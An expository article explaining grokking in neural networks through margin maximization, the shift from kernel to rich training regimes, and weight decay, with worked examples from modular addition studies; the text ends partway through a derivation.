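# Margin Maximization as an Explanation of Grokking and Late Feature Learning

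## Grokking, margins and the two regimes of training

In grokking, a neural network fits its training data early but does no better than chance on other data, and begins to get the unseen cases right only after ten or even a thousand times as many training steps. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network does on a fixed set of examples. Researchers hold back other examples to test whether the network has found a rule or only stored the answers. In ordinary training, accuracy on the two sets rises roughly together, and practitioners expect only small gains after that. One family of explanations for the delay in grokking rests on the margin, roughly the lead that a network gives the right answer over the wrong ones.

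Power, Burda and colleagues named the effect in *Grokking* (2022), after presenting it at a workshop in 2021. They trained networks on some cells of a table for an operation on two symbols, such as addition or division modulo 97, and tested them on the rest. The symbols are arbitrary tokens, so the input doesn't show that 5 comes after 4. In their best-known run, a small transformer trained on half of the table for division mod 97 and fitted those cells almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other cells hardly moved before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up.

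The delay depended heavily on how much of the table the network was trained on. With plenty of data, the two accuracy curves stayed close together. For the table that composes permutations of five objects, with about 25 to 30% of the cells, removing another 1% of the data raised the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%, while the time to fit the training cells stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. On one polynomial, $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ mod 97, the network memorized the training cells but never generalized within the training budget, even when trained on 95% of the table. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, also induced delayed generalization on images, language and molecules.

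Most of the runs in the 2022 experiments used weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero. Weight decay more than halved the data that the network needed compared with most other interventions. But Power and colleagues left it out of the run on division to show how late generalization can begin. So weight decay speeds up grokking a great deal in these experiments, though grokking can happen without it.

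### A run on addition mod 97

A simpler experiment serves better as a fixed point of reference. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, trained a network on modular addition: from $a$ and $b$, predict $(a+b) \bmod 97$. There are $97^2 = 9{,}409$ pairs, and a random 40% of them, about 3,764, formed the training set. Each number enters as a row of 97 entries, all zero except for a single one in the position of that number, so a pair is a vector $x$ of length 194. The network has one hidden layer of 1,024 units:

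$$f(\theta; x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero and $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. The output is a list of 97 scores, one per possible answer, and the answer with the highest score is the prediction.

Lyu and colleagues used a simple training procedure to limit confounding factors. They trained with the standard cross-entropy loss, which is small when the correct answer scores far above the rest, and full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses the whole training set. The learning rate was 0.002 and the weight decay $10^{-4}$. Training accuracy reached 100% within about $10^6$ steps, while test accuracy was still about 1%, close to random guessing. At around $10^7$ steps, test accuracy jumped to 100%. Larger starting weights or weaker weight decay delayed the jump.

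### Why fitting the data settles so little

This network has about 299,000 weights for 3,764 training pairs, or nearly 80 weights per pair. Very many settings of the weights classify every training pair correctly. Training accuracy is 100% after both $10^6$ and $10^7$ steps, but test accuracy rises from about 1% to 100% between them. The test pairs never enter the loss, and the requirement to fit the training pairs does not favour a network that adds over one that has memorized those pairs.

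Something else about the training procedure must therefore determine the final weights. Implicit bias is a training procedure's tendency to reach some of the many solutions that fit rather than others. For example, a linear model with two coefficients exactly fits a single training example, the input $(1, 2)$ with target 2, whenever $\beta_1 + 2\beta_2 = 2$. The solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients is $(0.4,\ 0.8)$, which predicts 0.4 on the new input $(1, 0)$. The solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is $(0,\ 1)$, which predicts 0 on the same input.

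Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, showed that a training procedure can make either of these choices without an explicit penalty. They wrote each coefficient as a difference of two squared weights, started all the weights at the same value $\alpha$, and followed gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Very large $\alpha$ leads to the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, and very small $\alpha$ leads to the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. When only $r$ of the $d$ true coefficients are non-zero, the small-$\alpha$ solution generalizes from on the order of $r \log d$ examples, whereas the large-$\alpha$ solution needs on the order of $d$. With a number of examples between these two, both solutions fit the training data perfectly, but only the small-$\alpha$ solution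 predicts well on new data.

Weight decay is a more explicit influence. With strength $\lambda$ it adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda(\theta) = \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2 .$$

Here $\|\theta\|$ is the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. In the run on addition mod 97, the penalty shrinks every weight by a fraction $0.002 \times 10^{-4} = 2 \times 10^{-7}$ per step, so it alone would take five million steps to shrink the weights to 37% of their original size. This effect is very weak and acts on about the same timescale as the wait for the jump. The preference for small weights is explicit, but the kind of function that small weights produce is far less obvious, and Lyu and colleagues count that preference among the implicit biases.

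### Margin and homogeneity

For one training example $x$ with correct answer $y$, the margin is the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of a wrong one:

$$q(\theta; x, y) = f(\theta; x)[y] - \max_{y' \neq y} f(\theta; x)[y'].$$

For the pair $(3, 5)$, the margin is the score of 8 minus the highest score among the other 96 answers. It is positive exactly when the network gets the pair right. The margin of a whole dataset, $q_{\min}$, is the smallest margin of any example in it, so a single wrong answer makes $q_{\min}$ negative.

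Scaling up a network's weights can easily inflate its raw margin. A network is homogeneous of degree $L$ if multiplying all its weights by $c > 0$ multiplies its output by $c^L$, that is, $f(c\theta; x) = c^L f(\theta; x)$. ReLU networks without bias terms (constants added within a layer) have this property, with $L$ equal to the number of layers. The network for addition mod 97 is homogeneous of degree 2 despite its one bias term, $b_1$, because $b_1$ is inside the first layer and scales along with $W_1$. A constant added to the final scores would break the property.

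Suppose a toy network of degree 2 has one input, one hidden unit and two possible answers. The hidden weight is $w = 2$ and the output weights are $v_1 = 3$ and $v_2 = 1$. For the input 1, the hidden unit has the value 2 and the two scores are 6 and 2, so the margin is 4 if the first answer is correct. Doubling all three weights raises the hidden unit's value to 4 and the scores to 24 and 8, which quadruples the margin to 16. The cross-entropy loss drops from about 0.018 to about 0.0000001, although the network makes the same predictions as before.

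Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu is also the first author of the grokking paper), remove this effect by dividing by the norm to the power $L$:

$$\bar\gamma(\theta) = \frac{q_{\min}(\theta)}{\|\theta\|^L} = q_{\min}\!\left(\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\right).$$

This is the normalized margin. In the toy network, the squared norm is $4 + 9 + 1 = 14$ before doubling the weights and 56 after, so the normalized margin is $4/14 = 0.286$ before and $16/56 = 0.286$ after. Only a change in the direction of the weight vector can raise it. For example, with $w = \sqrt{2}$, $v_1 = 1$ and $v_2 = -1$, the margin is $2\sqrt{2}$ and the squared norm is 4, so the normalized margin is 0.707, the maximum for this network.

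Homogeneity also makes it hard to explain grokking by the size of the weights alone. As Lyu and colleagues point out, a homogeneous network can represent the same classifiers at every norm. A small norm therefore cannot by itself make a network better at addition. If weight size matters, it must do so by affecting the path that training takes.

### The maximum-margin problem and its KKT points

A maximum-margin solution is a setting of the weights with the largest possible normalized margin on a dataset. Lyu and Li use an equivalent form that is easier to analyse, in which the margin stays fixed and the norm goes down:

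$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad q_n(\theta) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every training example } n.$$

The equivalence follows from rescaling. Multiplying any weights with a positive margin $q_{\min}$ by $q_{\min}^{-1/L}$ makes the margin exactly 1 and the squared norm $\bar\gamma^{-2/L}$, so a smaller norm at margin 1 is equivalent to a larger normalized margin. In the toy network, the weights $(2, 3, 1)$ shrink to $(1, 1.5, 0.5)$, with squared norm 3.5, while the best direction has squared norm 1.41 at margin 1.

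The weight decay penalty favors a small norm, and the loss favors a large margin. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) relies on a 2019 theorem of Wei and co-workers that connects the two. By this theorem, if a homogeneous network can separate the data, then as $\lambda$ goes to zero, the normalized margin of the weights that minimize the cross-entropy loss plus penalty approaches its largest possible value. The theorem applies only to weights that minimize this objective, and gradient descent may not reach them.

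What one can usually prove about gradient descent is weaker. A Karush–Kuhn–Tucker point, or KKT point, satisfies the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. For the problem above, and for a smooth network, $\theta$ is a KKT point if every margin is at least 1 and there are numbers $\mu_n \ge 0$ with

$$\theta = \sum_n \mu_n \nabla q_n(\theta), \qquad \mu_n\,(q_n(\theta) - 1) = 0 \ \text{ for all } n.$$

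By the right-hand condition, $\mu_n$ can be nonzero only for examples whose margin is exactly 1, the smallest allowed. The weights are therefore a combination of the gradients of those examples alone.

For linear models a KKT point is the optimum, but for deeper networks it need not be. For example, let $f = u_1^2 x_1 + u_2^2 x_2$, with the single training input $(1, 2)$ and a positive label, so that the margin is $u_1^2 + 2u_2^2$. The weights $(1, 0)$ satisfy both conditions with $\mu = 1/2$, and their normalized margin is 1. The weights $(0, \sqrt{1/2})$ also satisfy them, and their normalized margin is 2. In this example, any non-zero $u_2$ lets gradient flow escape the point with the smaller margin. However, Lyu and Li warn that without further assumptions on the network, it is easy to construct examples in which gradient descent fails to reach the maximum margin. Convergence to a KKT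 point of the margin problem therefore does not imply convergence to the maximum-margin solution.

### Fixed features and changing features

The other half of the vocabulary describes the early part of training. Close to its starting weights $\theta_0$, any smooth network is approximately linear in the weights:

$$f(\theta; x) \approx f(\theta_0; x) + \langle \nabla_\theta f(\theta_0; x),\ \theta - \theta_0 \rangle .$$

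The gradient $\nabla_\theta f(\theta_0; x)$ has one entry per weight and works as a list of features of the input $x$. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced the similarity measure that belongs to these features, the neural tangent kernel or NTK. For a network with a single output it is

$$K_\theta(x, x') = \langle \nabla_\theta f(\theta; x),\ \nabla_\theta f(\theta; x') \rangle .$$

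If the kernel $K_\theta(x, x')$ is large, a training step that raises the output on $x$ also raises it on $x'$. If it is zero, a small step on $x$ does not change the output on $x'$. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers the kernel stays constant throughout training. The network then behaves like a linear model on fixed features, which the architecture and starting weights determine.

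Infinite width is one way to reach the lazy regime. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, attributed the behaviour to scale instead, and showed that homogeneous networks of ordinary width also enter the regime when their initial weights are large enough and their initial outputs stay bounded. For example, if both weights in the model $f = uv$ start at $\alpha$, each must move by about $1/(2\alpha)$ to raise the output by 1, which is a relative change of $1/(2\alpha^2)$. With $\alpha = 10$, that is half a percent. The features of this model are $v$ and $u$ themselves, so the model can fit a target 1 above its initial output with almost no change in its features.

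Woodworth and colleagues use the now-standard names "kernel regime" and "rich regime". In the kernel regime, $K_{\theta(t)} \approx K_{\theta(0)}$ throughout the period in question. In the rich regime, also called feature learning, the kernel changes and adapts to the data. Weight decay requires a slightly looser definition of the kernel regime, because it can shrink the weights a great deal while hardly changing their direction. In a homogeneous network, this shrinkage only multiplies the kernel by a constant and preserves the relative similarities between inputs, and Lyu and colleagues treat this as the kernel regime as well.

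A kernel solution can fit the training data perfectly and still predict badly on new data. Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on 100-dimensional data generated by a network with three hidden units. Test performance worsened as the initial weights grew, until it levelled off at exactly that of the linearized model. Convolutional networks for images also did worse as their training became lazier. Sometimes, however, the kernel regime's fixed features suit the task, and the network can generalize well without later feature learning.

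### The explanation in four claims

The margin explanation of grokking combines four claims, any of which could fail while the others hold. First, large starting weights keep the network in the kernel regime early in training, where it fits the training pairs with features unsuited to modular addition, so test accuracy stays at chance. Second, further training slowly increases the normalized margin, usually because of weight decay. Third, in the weights that maximize the normalized margin on this task, each hidden unit carries a cosine wave of a single frequency, a Fourier feature. Fourth, a network with this structure answers unseen pairs correctly. The proofs cover these claims unevenly. Lyu and colleagues prove that training moves from the kernel regime to a KKT point of the margin problem, but they assume smooth homogeneous networks, two classes, zero output at the start and a starting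 scale $\alpha$ that goes to infinity. Their own experiment on modular addition, with ReLU units and 97 classes, doesn't meet those assumptions. Morwani and colleagues prove the result on Fourier features for networks with squared activations trained on all $p^2$ pairs, which leaves no unseen pairs on which to generalize.

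## The early phase, when the network acts as a fixed kernel method

A network with large starting weights can fit its training data while its weight vector hardly changes direction. Lyu and colleagues prove this for gradient flow that starts at $\alpha\bar\theta$, where $\bar\theta$ is a fixed weight vector and $\alpha$ is the initialization scale. They choose $\bar\theta$ so that the network outputs zero on every input. In their experiments with enlarged weights, they did this by setting the last layer to zero. Without zero initial output, a large $\alpha$ produces huge random outputs at the start and makes training unstable.

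Weight decay on its own would shrink the starting weights to $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}\bar\theta$ by time $t$. Let $s = \alpha e^{-\lambda t}$ be this shrinking scale, and let $\delta$ be the change of direction that comes from fitting the data, so that $\theta = s(\bar\theta + \delta)$. In a homogeneous network of degree $L$ the scale comes out in front, and for small $\delta$ the rest is nearly linear:

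$$f(\theta; x) = s^L f(\bar\theta + \delta; x) \approx s^L\big(f(\bar\theta; x) + \langle \nabla f(\bar\theta; x), \delta\rangle\big) = s^L \langle \nabla f(\bar\theta; x), \delta\rangle .$$

The term $f(\bar\theta; x)$ drops out because it is zero. At the start $s = \alpha$, so the factor in front is $\alpha^L$. With $\alpha = 100$ and $L = 2$, this factor is 10,000, so a $\delta$ whose inner product with the gradient is only 0.001 changes the output by 10, which is more than enough to fit an example. Such a small $\delta$ barely changes the gradients, and therefore the NTK features. Raising $\alpha$ improves the approximation because the $\delta$ needed to fit the data shrinks roughly as $s^{-L}$.

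Because weight decay changes the norm so much, the proof has to track the norm and the direction separately. For example, with $\alpha = 100$ and $\lambda = 10^{-4}$, the weights shrink to a tenth of their original size by time 23,000, or 11.5 million steps at a learning rate of 0.002. At that point $s^2$ is still 100, so a small change of direction can fit the data.

### A maximum margin over fixed features

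Lyu and colleagues also identify which solution gradient flow finds in this phase. Their theorem labels the two classes $y = \pm 1$ and uses the exponential loss $e^{-yf}$. It assumes that some linear classifier on the features $\nabla f(\bar\theta; x)$ gets every training example right, which is a mild condition when the network has more weights than examples. Let $h^*$ be the unit vector that separates these features with the largest margin, and let $\gamma_{\mathrm{ntk}}$ be that margin:

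$$\gamma_{\mathrm{ntk}} = \max_{\|h\| = 1}\ \min_i\ y_i \langle \nabla f(\bar\theta; x_i), h\rangle .$$

Theorem 3.4 of their paper then states that for every constant $c$ between 0 and 1, at time $T = \frac{1-c}{\lambda}\log\alpha$,

$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty} \frac{f(\theta(T); x)}{Z(\alpha)} = \langle \nabla f(\bar\theta; x), h^*\rangle, \qquad Z(\alpha) = \frac{1}{\gamma_{\mathrm{ntk}}}\log\frac{\alpha^c}{\lambda},$$

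for every input $x$, seen or unseen. In this limit $\lambda$ goes to zero as a power of $\alpha$. Dividing by the positive number $Z$ does not change the sign of the output. For large $\alpha$, the network therefore classifies inputs as the maximum-margin linear classifier on its initial NTK features does. This classifier is a support vector machine, a method much older than deep learning, with the NTK as its kernel.

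At time $T$ the scale $s$ equals $\alpha^c$, so the change of direction is about $Z\alpha^{-cL}h^*$. Since $Z$ grows only logarithmically, this change goes to zero as $\alpha$ grows. But as $c$ approaches 0, $T$ approaches $\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\alpha$ and $s$ approaches 1, where the multiplier no longer keeps the change small and the kernel phase ends.

Training therefore maximizes a margin long before the network generalizes. The early margin problem minimizes $\frac12\|h\|^2$ subject to $y_i\langle\nabla f(\bar\theta; x_i), h\rangle \ge 1$, where the features $\nabla f(\bar\theta; x_i)$ are fixed and only their weighting $h$ can vary. The late margin problem lets all the network's weights vary, so the features can change too. Because its features are fixed, the early problem is convex and gradient flow reaches its global optimum, whereas Lyu and colleagues can guarantee only a KKT point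 in the late phase.

Whether the early solution predicts well depends on the task. Lyu and colleagues show this with a diagonal linear network of the form Woodworth and colleagues studied, $f = \sum_k (u_k^2 - v_k^2)\,x_k$, with every weight starting at $\alpha$. Its initial features are $(2x, -2x)$, so the early phase finds the linear classifier with the largest Euclidean margin. Lyu and colleagues trained the network on 256 examples with 100,000 coordinates each, where the labels depended on only three coordinates. It quickly fitted the examples but failed on new ones. When they instead drew labels from a linear classifier with a large Euclidean margin, the early phase gave 100% test accuracy from 32 examples.

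### Why relabelling the numbers defeats a kernel

Transformers and simpler networks, trained in many ways, all fail at first on modular addition. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) trace this failure to a symmetry these learners share. They study a network with squared hidden units, $f = V\,(W(e_a, e_b))^2$, where $e_a$ encodes $a$ as in the run on addition mod 97. In their regression version of the task, the input is one of $p^3$ possible triples $(a, b, k)$, and the target is $p$ if $k \equiv a + b \pmod p$ and 0 otherwise. In the classification version, the input is one of $p^2$ pairs $(a, b)$, and the network has to pick $k$.

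A relabelling $T$ scrambles the names of the numbers, with one permutation $\sigma_1$ for $a$, another $\sigma_2$ for $b$ and a third $\sigma_3$ for $k$. A learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ is permutation-equivariant if, for every training set and every $T$,

$$\mathcal{A}\big(\{(T(x_i), y_i)\}\big)\circ T \ \overset{d}{=}\ \mathcal{A}\big(\{(x_i, y_i)\}\big),$$

where the sign means that the two sides have the same distribution over the random starting weights. In other words, if one scrambles the names in the training set, trains, and then asks the scrambled question, the predictions follow the same distribution as without any scrambling.

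Gradient descent from random weights has this property. Suppose $T$ swaps 5 and 42 in the first position. Each number enters the network through its own column of $W$, so relabelling the data swaps the roles of columns 5 and 42. The starting weights are independent draws from one distribution, so a network with these two columns swapped is as likely as the original. If the original network trains on the original data and the swapped network trains on the relabelled data, they remain identical except for the swap after every gradient step. Mohamadi and colleagues extend the argument to Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size of each weight, and, with small modifications, to transformers.

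The learner therefore has the same expected error on the true addition table as on any scrambled table, in which the answer to $(a, b)$ is the $k$ with $\sigma_1(a) + \sigma_2(b) \equiv \sigma_3(k)$, so its expected error on the true table equals its expected error averaged over all scrambled ones.

Equivariance alone does not prevent generalization, because the full training run is also equivariant and eventually generalizes. The obstacle arises when the learner is also a kernel method, meaning that it predicts with $\sum_i \mu_i K(x, x_i)$ for a kernel $K$ chosen independently of the data. The $n$ coefficients $\mu_i$ may depend on the labels in any way, so this definition includes maximum-margin classifiers. But the predictors for all possible labels lie in the same $n$-dimensional space of functions. For the learner to generalize, that space would have to contain a good approximation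 to every scrambled table.

Mohamadi and colleagues calculate how close it can come. Write a scrambled table as a vector $\Psi$ with $p^3$ entries, 1 where the equation holds and 0 elsewhere. Each table has $p^2$ ones, so its squared length is $p^2$. On average, an $n$-dimensional space captures at most the sum of the $n$ largest eigenvalues of $\mathbb{E}[\Psi\Psi^\top]$, and they bound this sum by

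$$p + \frac{n}{p}\,e^{2/(p-1)} .$$

The first term comes from the constant function, since a fraction $1/p$ of the entries is 1 in every table. Each further direction captures about $1/p$ out of the total $p^2$, and no direction is much more useful than another. What remains is the error. As a share of the squared loss of a predictor that always returns zero, the expected squared loss over all triples is at least

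$$1 - \frac1p - \frac{n}{p^3}\,e^{2/(p-1)} .$$

Mohamadi and colleagues prove that, for some constant $C > 0$, an equivariant kernel method trained on fewer than $Cp^3$ triples has at least half the expected loss of the zero predictor. In classification, one labelled pair carries the same information as $p$ triples, so the same holds below $Cp^2$ pairs. To do better, such a method needs a constant fraction of all possible data in both settings. For the late phase, they show that networks with a large margin generalize from a fraction that shrinks as $p$ grows.

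### Fitting the data with the same kernel

Grokking requires the early kernel method to fit its training data despite its poor test loss. For the regression task, Mohamadi and colleagues prove that kernel regression with the network's initial NTK reaches zero training loss with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the hidden layer has more than $36\,\rho\log(n/\delta)$ units. Here $\rho$ is the number of times the most common $k$ appears in the training set, usually on the order of $n/p$. The result holds for any labels that do not contradict each other, including random ones. With fewer than $n/(3p)$ units, there are labels that the kernel cannot fit.

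The two thresholds differ only by a logarithmic factor and constants, but the constants are large. For $n = p^2$ triples and $p = 97$, the theorem requires more than 48,000 hidden units to guarantee zero loss with 99% probability, while the lower threshold is about 32. One of the regression experiments uses only $4p$ units, or 388 at this $p$. The theorem makes memorization in the kernel regime plausible for such networks but does not prove it at that width.

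### What a bound on squared loss leaves open

Mohamadi and colleagues prove an explicit formula in their appendix that largely makes up for the unspecified constant in the main theorems. The constant matters because most experiments on modular addition also train on a constant fraction of the data. For $p = 97$ and 40% of the pairs, as in the run that Lyu and colleagues report, the formula implies that any equivariant kernel method has a squared loss at least 0.58 times that of the zero predictor. A lookup table that returns the correct targets for the training pairs and zero for all others has a loss 0.60 times that of the zero predictor, so no equivariant kernel method can do much better here than rote memorization. At this $p$, the loss is guaranteed to be at least half the zero predictor's when training on up to about 48% of the pairs.

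A more serious limitation is that the theorem bounds loss rather than accuracy. A predictor that gives the correct answer a score of $0.01p$ and every other answer a score of zero has 100% accuracy, yet its squared loss is 98% of the zero predictor's. The lower bound therefore does not rule out an equivariant kernel method that answers every unseen pair correctly with tiny margins. Experiments show test accuracy near chance, which the theorem does not establish. Mohamadi and colleagues conjecture that permutation equivariance also limits accuracy, but do not prove it.

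Later work uses the same kind of symmetry but does not settle this point. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) includes a lower bound for any learner that treats the names of the answers symmetrically. The bound relies on the learner being unable to distinguish between answers that never occur in the training set. With 3,764 training pairs and 97 answers, each answer occurs about 39 times, so the bound is almost trivial for such a run. It also covers networks that learn features, so it cannot separate the early phase from the late one. *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (2026) proves lower bounds for several families of symmetric learners, including ridge regression and support vector machines with symmetric kernels. These bounds are for learning the Möbius function, which assigns $-1$, 0 or 1 to a whole number according to its prime factors, so they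 do not carry over directly to modular addition.

### Measuring how much the kernel changes

To test whether real networks stay in the kernel regime while they fit the data, Mohamadi and colleagues computed the NTK on the training pairs at each stage of training and measured its distance from the initial kernel, $\|K_t - K_0\|$. In classification with cross-entropy loss, the change was negligible until the network had fitted the training data and drastic afterwards. In regression, where they used 20,000 random data points and an approximation of the kernel, the change was orders of magnitude larger after fitting than before. The same pattern appeared in a one-layer transformer trained by gradient descent.

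The small change in the kernel before fitting is good evidence for a kernel phase, but the large change afterwards is harder to interpret because rescaling the weights also rescales the kernel. In a network of degree 3, such as theirs, doubling every weight multiplies the kernel by 16. If the weights grow after the network has fitted the data, as they tend to under cross-entropy loss, part of the measured change comes only from that growth.

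Changing the scale of the starting weights tests more directly whether large ones cause the kernel phase. If they do, small ones should prevent it, since the weights then have to grow and change direction before the network can fit anything. Mohamadi and colleagues reduced the initialization scale in both versions of the task, and the gap between training and test accuracy shrank until it vanished. Their regression runs used $p = 47$ and about 11% of all triples. At that fraction, the explicit bound implies that an equivariant kernel method's loss is at least 86% of the zero predictor's.

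With small initialization, however, training accuracy rose later, and test accuracy reached its final level later than in the runs with a delay between the two. The gap closed mainly because the network no longer fitted the data early. This supports the claim that the early fit takes place in the kernel regime, but small initialization is not a practical fix for slow generalization. *Position* (2025), which argues for studying simple linear networks first, treats grokking as a special case of poor initialization. It lists other changes with the same effect as smaller weights, such as larger targets or a smaller output scale.

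### Kernel first, features later in polynomial regression

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, proposed the same account of the early phase independently of modular addition. Their main task is simple enough to calculate which functions the initial kernel learns easily. The inputs $x$ are random vectors with $D$ coordinates, and the target is $y = \frac12(\beta\cdot x)^2$ for a fixed direction $\beta$. The network is

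$$f(x) = \frac{\kappa}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \phi(w_i\cdot x), \qquad \phi(h) = h + \frac{\epsilon}{2}h^2 ,$$

where $\kappa$ is a fixed output scale. (Kumar and colleagues call it $\alpha$, but it is not the scale of the starting weights.) A large $\kappa$ has much the same effect as large starting weights.

The initial NTK has eigenvalue $1/D$ for linear functions but only of order $1/D^2$ for general quadratic ones. Kernel regression learns functions with larger eigenvalues more readily, so it needs on the order of $D^2$ examples to learn the target, while a network whose hidden weights turn towards $\beta$ needs only on the order of $D$. When the number of examples is between $D$ and $D^2$, the network can generalize only after it has learned features.

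Kumar and colleagues trained this network by plain gradient descent without weight decay. At first, training loss fell while test loss rose, because the network was fitting a quadratic target partly with linear functions. After one or two thousand passes over the data, the hidden weights began to align with $\beta$, and test loss fell. A larger $\kappa$ lengthened the delay, and a small enough $\kappa$ removed it. Decreasing $\epsilon$, which makes the initial features less suited to the target, also lengthened the delay but lowered the final test loss. The network never generalized with 50 examples, grokked with 120, and generalized without delay with 500.

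In another experiment they kept $\kappa$ fixed and changed only the labels. The inputs were random, and the labels in each run were one eigenvector of the initial kernel matrix, numbered from the largest eigenvalue down. With the first eigenvector, which the kernel learns most easily, training and test loss fell together. With the 70th the network grokked, and with the 100th it never generalized. This isolates the mismatch between the initial features and the target as a cause of the delay.

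Kumar and colleagues also used their account to argue against explanations that rely on falling weight norm. They trained a network with 100 hidden units on addition mod 23, with squared loss and no weight decay, and saw grokking while the weight norm increased. Liu and colleagues had produced grokking on the MNIST handwritten digits by enlarging the starting weights. Kumar and colleagues removed the delay by reducing only $\kappa$, with the same starting weights. In their view, a large initial norm matters because it makes the network nearly linear in its weights. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal role of the weight norm as unclear.

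The kernel lower bound is also vacuous for the mod 23 run. Kumar and colleagues trained on 90% of the pairs, and for $p = 23$ the explicit formula then gives a slightly negative number. The theorem on modular addition therefore cannot explain the delay in that experiment, even if the network did begin in the kernel regime.

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) supports the same order of events with a formal analysis, in which training converges quickly to the kernel-regime solution and then moves slowly towards the rich-regime solution. It is less certain how well this describes the transformers in which grokking first appeared. Kumar and colleagues replicated a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Reducing $\kappa$ eliminated grokking there too. But the transformer's loss departed early from that of its linear approximation,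 and the network still grokked. They concluded that a transition from the kernel to the rich regime is sufficient for delayed generalization but not necessary.

In the transformer of Mohamadi and colleagues, by contrast, the kernel barely moved until the network had fitted the training data. They trained it with plain gradient descent and a penalty of strength $10^{-20}$, so the likely causes of the difference are the optimizer and the much stronger weight decay in Kumar and colleagues' experiment. Kumar and colleagues attribute the early departure to weight decay and note that adaptive optimizers may also contribute. A departure from the linear approximation at the starting weights need not mean that the features have changed, since weight decay can shrink the weights without changing their direction. Kumar and colleagues' comparison of losses does not distinguish shrinking weights from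 changing features.

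## How weight decay ends the kernel phase

Weight decay ends the kernel phase by shrinking the large multiplier $s^L$ that lets a tiny change of direction $\delta$ fit the data. The output is about $s^L\langle \nabla f(\bar\theta; x), \delta\rangle$, where $s = \alpha e^{-\lambda t}$. If $s$ halves in a network of degree $L = 2$, $\delta$ has to become four times as large to keep the output the same.

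The analysis by Lyu and colleagues gives the size of this change. Near the end of the phase it is roughly

$$\|\delta\| \approx \frac{\log(1/\lambda)}{\gamma_{\mathrm{ntk}}\, s^L},$$

where $\log(1/\lambda)$ is the order of the margin that training maintains on the data. Once $\delta$ is no longer small beside $\bar\theta$, the gradients $\nabla f(\theta; x)$ differ noticeably from their initial values, and the linear approximation breaks down. From then on the network can keep fitting the data only by changing direction, which also changes its features. Setting the right-hand side to 1 and solving for $t$ gives the time of the switch:

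$$t \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\log\alpha - \frac{1}{L}\log\frac{\log(1/\lambda)}{\gamma_{\mathrm{ntk}}}\right).$$

When $\alpha$ grows and $\lambda$ shrinks as a power of $\alpha$, the second term grows only like $\log\log\alpha$. The first term dominates, so $t_g = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\alpha$.

A network with two weights shows where $\log(1/\lambda)$ comes from. Let $f = uv$, with one training example of label $+1$, the exponential loss and $u = v = r$. The loss plus penalty is then $e^{-r^2} + \lambda r^2$, which is smallest at $r^2 = \log(1/\lambda)$. For $\lambda = 10^{-4}$, the margin $r^2$ settles at 9.2, because a larger margin would reduce the loss by less than it adds to the penalty. If both weights start at 100, decay brings them down to about 3 in $3.5/\lambda$ time units, where the gradient of the loss balances the decay. Lyu and colleagues prove more generally that after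 the kernel phase, the weight norm stays on the order of $(\log\frac{1}{\lambda})^{1/L}$.

Large starting weights also speed up the early fit. The gradients of a network of degree $L$ scale as $\alpha^{L-1}$, so the NTK scales as $\alpha^{2(L-1)}$. With $L = 2$ and $\alpha = 100$, the outputs initially respond to the loss 10,000 times as fast as with $\alpha = 1$. In the limit of large $\alpha$, the network fits the data almost immediately in the continuous time of gradient flow. A larger $\alpha$ therefore widens the gap between fitting and generalizing, because the network fits earlier and generalizes later.

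### Reaching a KKT point

Theorem 3.5 of Lyu and colleagues describes the weights after the switch, under the same assumptions as their theorem on the kernel phase. For every constant $c > 0$ and every sequence of scales $\alpha_k$ that goes to infinity, there are times $t_k$ with

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\alpha_k \ \le\ t_k\ \le\ \frac{1+c}{\lambda}\log\alpha_k$$

such that every limit point of $\theta(t_k)/\|\theta(t_k)\|$ has the direction of a KKT point of the margin problem, which asks for the smallest norm with every margin at least 1. They prove a parallel theorem for regression, where the network has to match the targets exactly with the smallest possible norm.

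The proof does not follow the weights along their path. Under gradient flow the loss plus penalty, $\mathcal{L}_\lambda$, can only fall, and it falls at a rate equal to the squared length of its gradient. By the end of the kernel phase it is already down to the order of $\lambda(\log\frac1\lambda)^{2/L}$. It cannot go below zero, so it cannot keep falling quickly for a further period of about $\frac1\lambda\log\frac1\lambda$. At some moment in that period the squared gradient must therefore be at most on the order of

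$$\frac{\lambda(\log\frac1\lambda)^{2/L}}{\frac1\lambda\log\frac1\lambda} = \lambda^2\left(\log\tfrac1\lambda\right)^{2/L-1}.$$

At such a moment the pull of the loss and the pull of weight decay nearly cancel:

$$\lambda\theta \approx \frac1n\sum_i e^{-q_i(\theta)}\,\nabla q_i(\theta).$$

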